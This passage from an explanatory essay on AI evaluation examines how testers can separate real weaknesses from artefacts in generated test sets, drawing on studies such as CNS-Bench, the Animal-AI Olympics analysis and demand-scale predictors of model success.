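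If we take e = 0.05 for Prabhu and colleagues' results and make the extreme assumption that the classifiers failed every faulty image, the formula raises ConvNeXt's score on the chosen edits from 81.2 to 85.5 per cent. That is slightly above its score on the original photographs, so faulty labels alone could explain its whole drop. With the same correction, ResNet-50 would still have lost about 2 points and CLIP more than 5.

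Generating more cases doesn't remove this kind of error, so an observed rate of 0.70 could still mean a true rate of 0.76, however large the family. ICLR Blogposts argues that generated tests are still a good trade-off because testers can estimate and correct their system error, while human-made tests, which have none, are too small to avoid large sampling errors. But human-made tests can have system error too. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that flaws in widely used agent benchmarks can distort measured performance by up to 100 per cent.

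The formula is also safest when the tester applies it to each attribute value separately. If most of the faulty images are in the heaviest snow, a single correction for the whole family will leave a false decline in performance.

### When performance declines with distance

CNS-Bench includes 14 changes of weather and style, each at five levels of severity. A classifier's *failure point* for an image is the lowest severity at which it gets the image wrong. Tests of more than 40 classifiers showed that their ranking could change with severity, so testing at only one level could favour the wrong model.

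A decline of this kind suggests that the classifier depends on likeness to its training images, but it could also occur because heavy snow hides the object. Comparing the classifier with people helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the classifier's accuracy falls from 90 per cent in light snow to 50 per cent in heavy snow. If people's accuracy falls only from 98 to 95 per cent, the object is still recognisable and the weakness is in the classifier. If people's accuracy falls to 60 per cent instead, much of the classifier's decline comes from the object being harder to recognise.

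The tester can also match difficulty by comparing familiar and unfamiliar cases that people find equally hard. For written tasks, this includes matching the number of steps. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. The exercise is harder than any one of its sums because small chances of error add up, as they did on the grid puzzles where a model had to pass all five tests.

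Performance can also decline across a generated family because the search is designed to find harder tasks. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes additions to the caption, a diffusion model generates the images, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still visible. The method keeps the addition that makes the image hardest for ResNet-50 and builds on it in the next round. After three rounds, one image shows a dragonfly perched on a teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets.

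Accuracy fell with each round and ended about 45 per cent lower. Eight stronger classifiers that were not used in the search also became less accurate, so the images are hard for more than ResNet-50. Each round makes the picture stranger but also adds another stage of selection for difficulty, so the decline can't be attributed to strangeness alone. The pictures also become more crowded. A classifier that has to give one answer and answers "cup" has named something that is in the picture, and the detector would not catch this problem because the dragonfly is there too. A second set of images with the same number of randomly chosen additions would help to show how much of the decline comes from selection.

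### When everything gets worse by the same amount

An equal drop in performance at every attribute value may come from a general weakness in the system or from a constant flaw in the generator. In Dünkel and colleagues' study, ResNet-50 recognised only 68 per cent of Stable Diffusion images to which they had added no snow or other change. The figure rose to 74 per cent after they adapted the generator to imitate ImageNet more closely. A tester who compared snowy generated images with real photographs would mistake the generator's effect for the snow's, so the right baseline is the generated image without snow.

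Unusual content can have the same effect. *What's in Common?* (2025) describes a benchmark on which AI models generally did worse with synthetic images than with real ones, even though the scenes were equally complex. The synthetic scenes included unusual backgrounds, such as green marble, and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control. The paper suggests that these images may have been harder because they differ from the models' training data. The gap was smaller for weaker models, possibly because they had less accuracy to lose.

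Some researchers would count such failures against the system anyway. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) argues that a GAN image need not look like a photograph, as long as people agree on what it shows. Five judges voted on each image, and if a classifier misread an image whose label the majority had confirmed, the error counted as a weakness. The vote mattered because the judges rejected about 53 of every 192 images before the researchers had altered them.

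This is a sound standard for deciding whether an answer is wrong. It doesn't explain why the system gave that answer or show whether it would do the same on a real photograph. If slight blurring from the decoder confuses a classifier, the classifier has a weakness, but a developer wouldn't fix it by collecting more pictures of snow.

### Repeating a sample in reality

The most direct control is to rebuild some of the generated cases with real objects, as the Veo researchers did with their robot scenes. The sample should include cases that the system passed. Suppose a system fails 20 per cent of the generated cases, and the tester rebuilds 50 failures and 50 passes chosen at random. In reality, the system fails on 40 of the 50 failures and 5 of the 50 passes. The estimated real failure rate is

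0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24

A third of these real failures come from cases that looked safe in the generated test. A tester who rebuilt only the cases that failed the generated test would have found that a fifth of them were false alarms and lowered the estimated failure rate to 16 per cent. The true rate was actually higher than the rate in the generated test.

### Equal averages, different failures

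Two systems can have the same score and fail for different reasons. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) showed this with results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents attempted tasks modelled on animal psychology experiments. The study used results from 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, which required agents to reach a reward in an open arena.

Three attributes were expected to make the task harder: how small the reward was, how far away it was, and whether it was behind the agent. Two others, the reward's colour and whether it was on the left or the right, were expected to make no difference. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and its limits were predictable. Sparklemotion's successes and failures followed no clear pattern in size or distance, but it did much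 better with the reward on one side than on the other.

Across all the agents, side had almost no correlation with success (0.02). An attribute that looks irrelevant in the pooled results can still matter a great deal for one system, so testers should look for patterns in each system separately.

The averages also depend on the mix of cases. Burnell and colleagues point out that an agent that passes 50 of 100 navigation trials would appear far better if the test added 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent. If it passed them all, its success rate would rise to 95 per cent without any improvement in its navigation. They propose dividing the cases into cells by attribute value and weighting each cell equally.

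The effects of direction and distance are hard to separate in the existing tasks, because most rewards were at middling distances and the ones behind the agent tended to be farther away. A generated family could include the missing combinations of direction and distance and remove the correlation between them.

Burnell and colleagues then tried to predict individual results on tasks they had set aside. Predictions from each agent's overall success rate were wrong 33.6 per cent of the time. A model that also used the three relevant attributes was wrong 20.6 per cent of the time, and adding colour and side lowered the error rate only to 19.7 per cent. Part of the improvement seems to come from a weak baseline, which guessed success and failure in proportion to the agent's record instead of always choosing the more likely outcome. Mean squared error, which compares the predicted probabilities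 with the outcomes, fell less, from 17.6 to 15.4 per cent with the relevant attributes.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Size and distance are useful only for tasks in an arena, but Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales meant to apply to almost any written task. The scales run from 0 to 5 and above and cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other minds. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale. The researchers then trained a predictor for each of 15 language models, using these ratings and a measure of how hard each answer was to guess.

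They judged the predictors by *AUROC*, the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that predicts the model's average score for every question scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The table compares the ratings with two methods that work from the wording of the question. Its figures are averages that give more weight to the stronger models.

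| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predicted no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but their predictions worsened less on new ones. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate on new benchmarks, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Predictions worsened most for models trained to reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough to make such models fail.

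Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after the work appeared in *Nature*, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. This figure may be an AUROC rather than a share of correct predictions, because the 2025 paper reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks.

For coding agents, Ge and colleagues used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the probability of success as

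P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β)

where θ_m is the ability of the language model, θ_s is the contribution of the *scaffold* (the tools and instructions around the model), β is the difficulty of the task, and σ turns the total into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the agent has an even chance. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent.

A new task has no record of successes from which to calculate β, so the researchers estimated it from features such as the task's description, its tests and a correct solution. On two benchmarks left out of training, the best predictors reached AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for predictions from each language model's average score. The same kind of model reached 0.91 when the true results were available for training, so the estimates left out much of what makes a task difficult. Ge and colleagues call them a coarse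 first estimate for designers of new benchmarks. A rough estimate can still be useful, since testing one agent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average.

Testers can also use such predictors to match difficulty without recruiting people. Suppose a model passes 90 per cent of published problems and 70 per cent of generated ones. If a predictor trained on the published problems predicts 72 per cent from the generated problems' demands, greater difficulty explains nearly all of the drop. If it predicts 88 per cent, most of the drop has another cause, perhaps that the model had memorised published answers. The tester would have to leave out Zhou and colleagues' scale for how unusual a question is, because otherwise the predictor could count unfamiliarity as difficulty.

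### A general ability or a wider rule?

A model might pass 95 per cent of a family of logic puzzles whose names, numbers and lengths all vary. Some researchers would then say that it can reason logically, while others would say only that it has learned a rule that covers this family.

If the tasks really are new, a large generated family rules out stored answers, but success on it doesn't show that a model is reasoning. ICLR Blogposts takes the more generous view that an endless supply of new tasks makes rote memorisation "mathematically impossible", so models have to rely on genuine reasoning. It notes that five settings with ten values each already turn one game level into 100,000 versions. However, a model can still use any rule that happens to work across the whole family, such as running right in CoinRun. The small language models that trained on generated grid puzzles did much better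 on new puzzles from the same families than on puzzles with other rules.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats an ability as a hypothesis. Nobody can observe "navigational skill" directly, so a tester infers it from performance. Testers are justified in talking about the skill as real only if doing so helps them predict results elsewhere. Burden also warns that a test that works for one kind of subject may not work for another. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test partly because it can't read. Conversely, a language model may pass a test designed for people by using a method that no person would use.

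By this standard, Zhou and colleagues' results are evidence of a pattern that extends beyond individual benchmarks, because the demand ratings helped to predict success on benchmarks that were not used to train the predictor. The results may also explain some conflicting reports about whether AI models can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90 per cent on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15 per cent on a demanding one.

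The results are weaker evidence that the 18 scales correspond to separate abilities. Predictors that used only six of the ratings did about as well, so a few broad measures of difficulty might account for most of the success. An AUROC of 0.75 also means that when the model got one question right and another wrong, the predictor gave the second a higher probability of success a quarter of the time.

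For the logic puzzles, the two views predict different results on a second family that has the same logical demands but a different format and a different generator. Suppose people find both families equally easy. If the model passes 93 per cent of the second, that supports the claim that it has a general ability. If it passes 40 per cent, it had probably learned a rule tied to the first family. By Chollet's standard, the second family would also have to be new to the developers.
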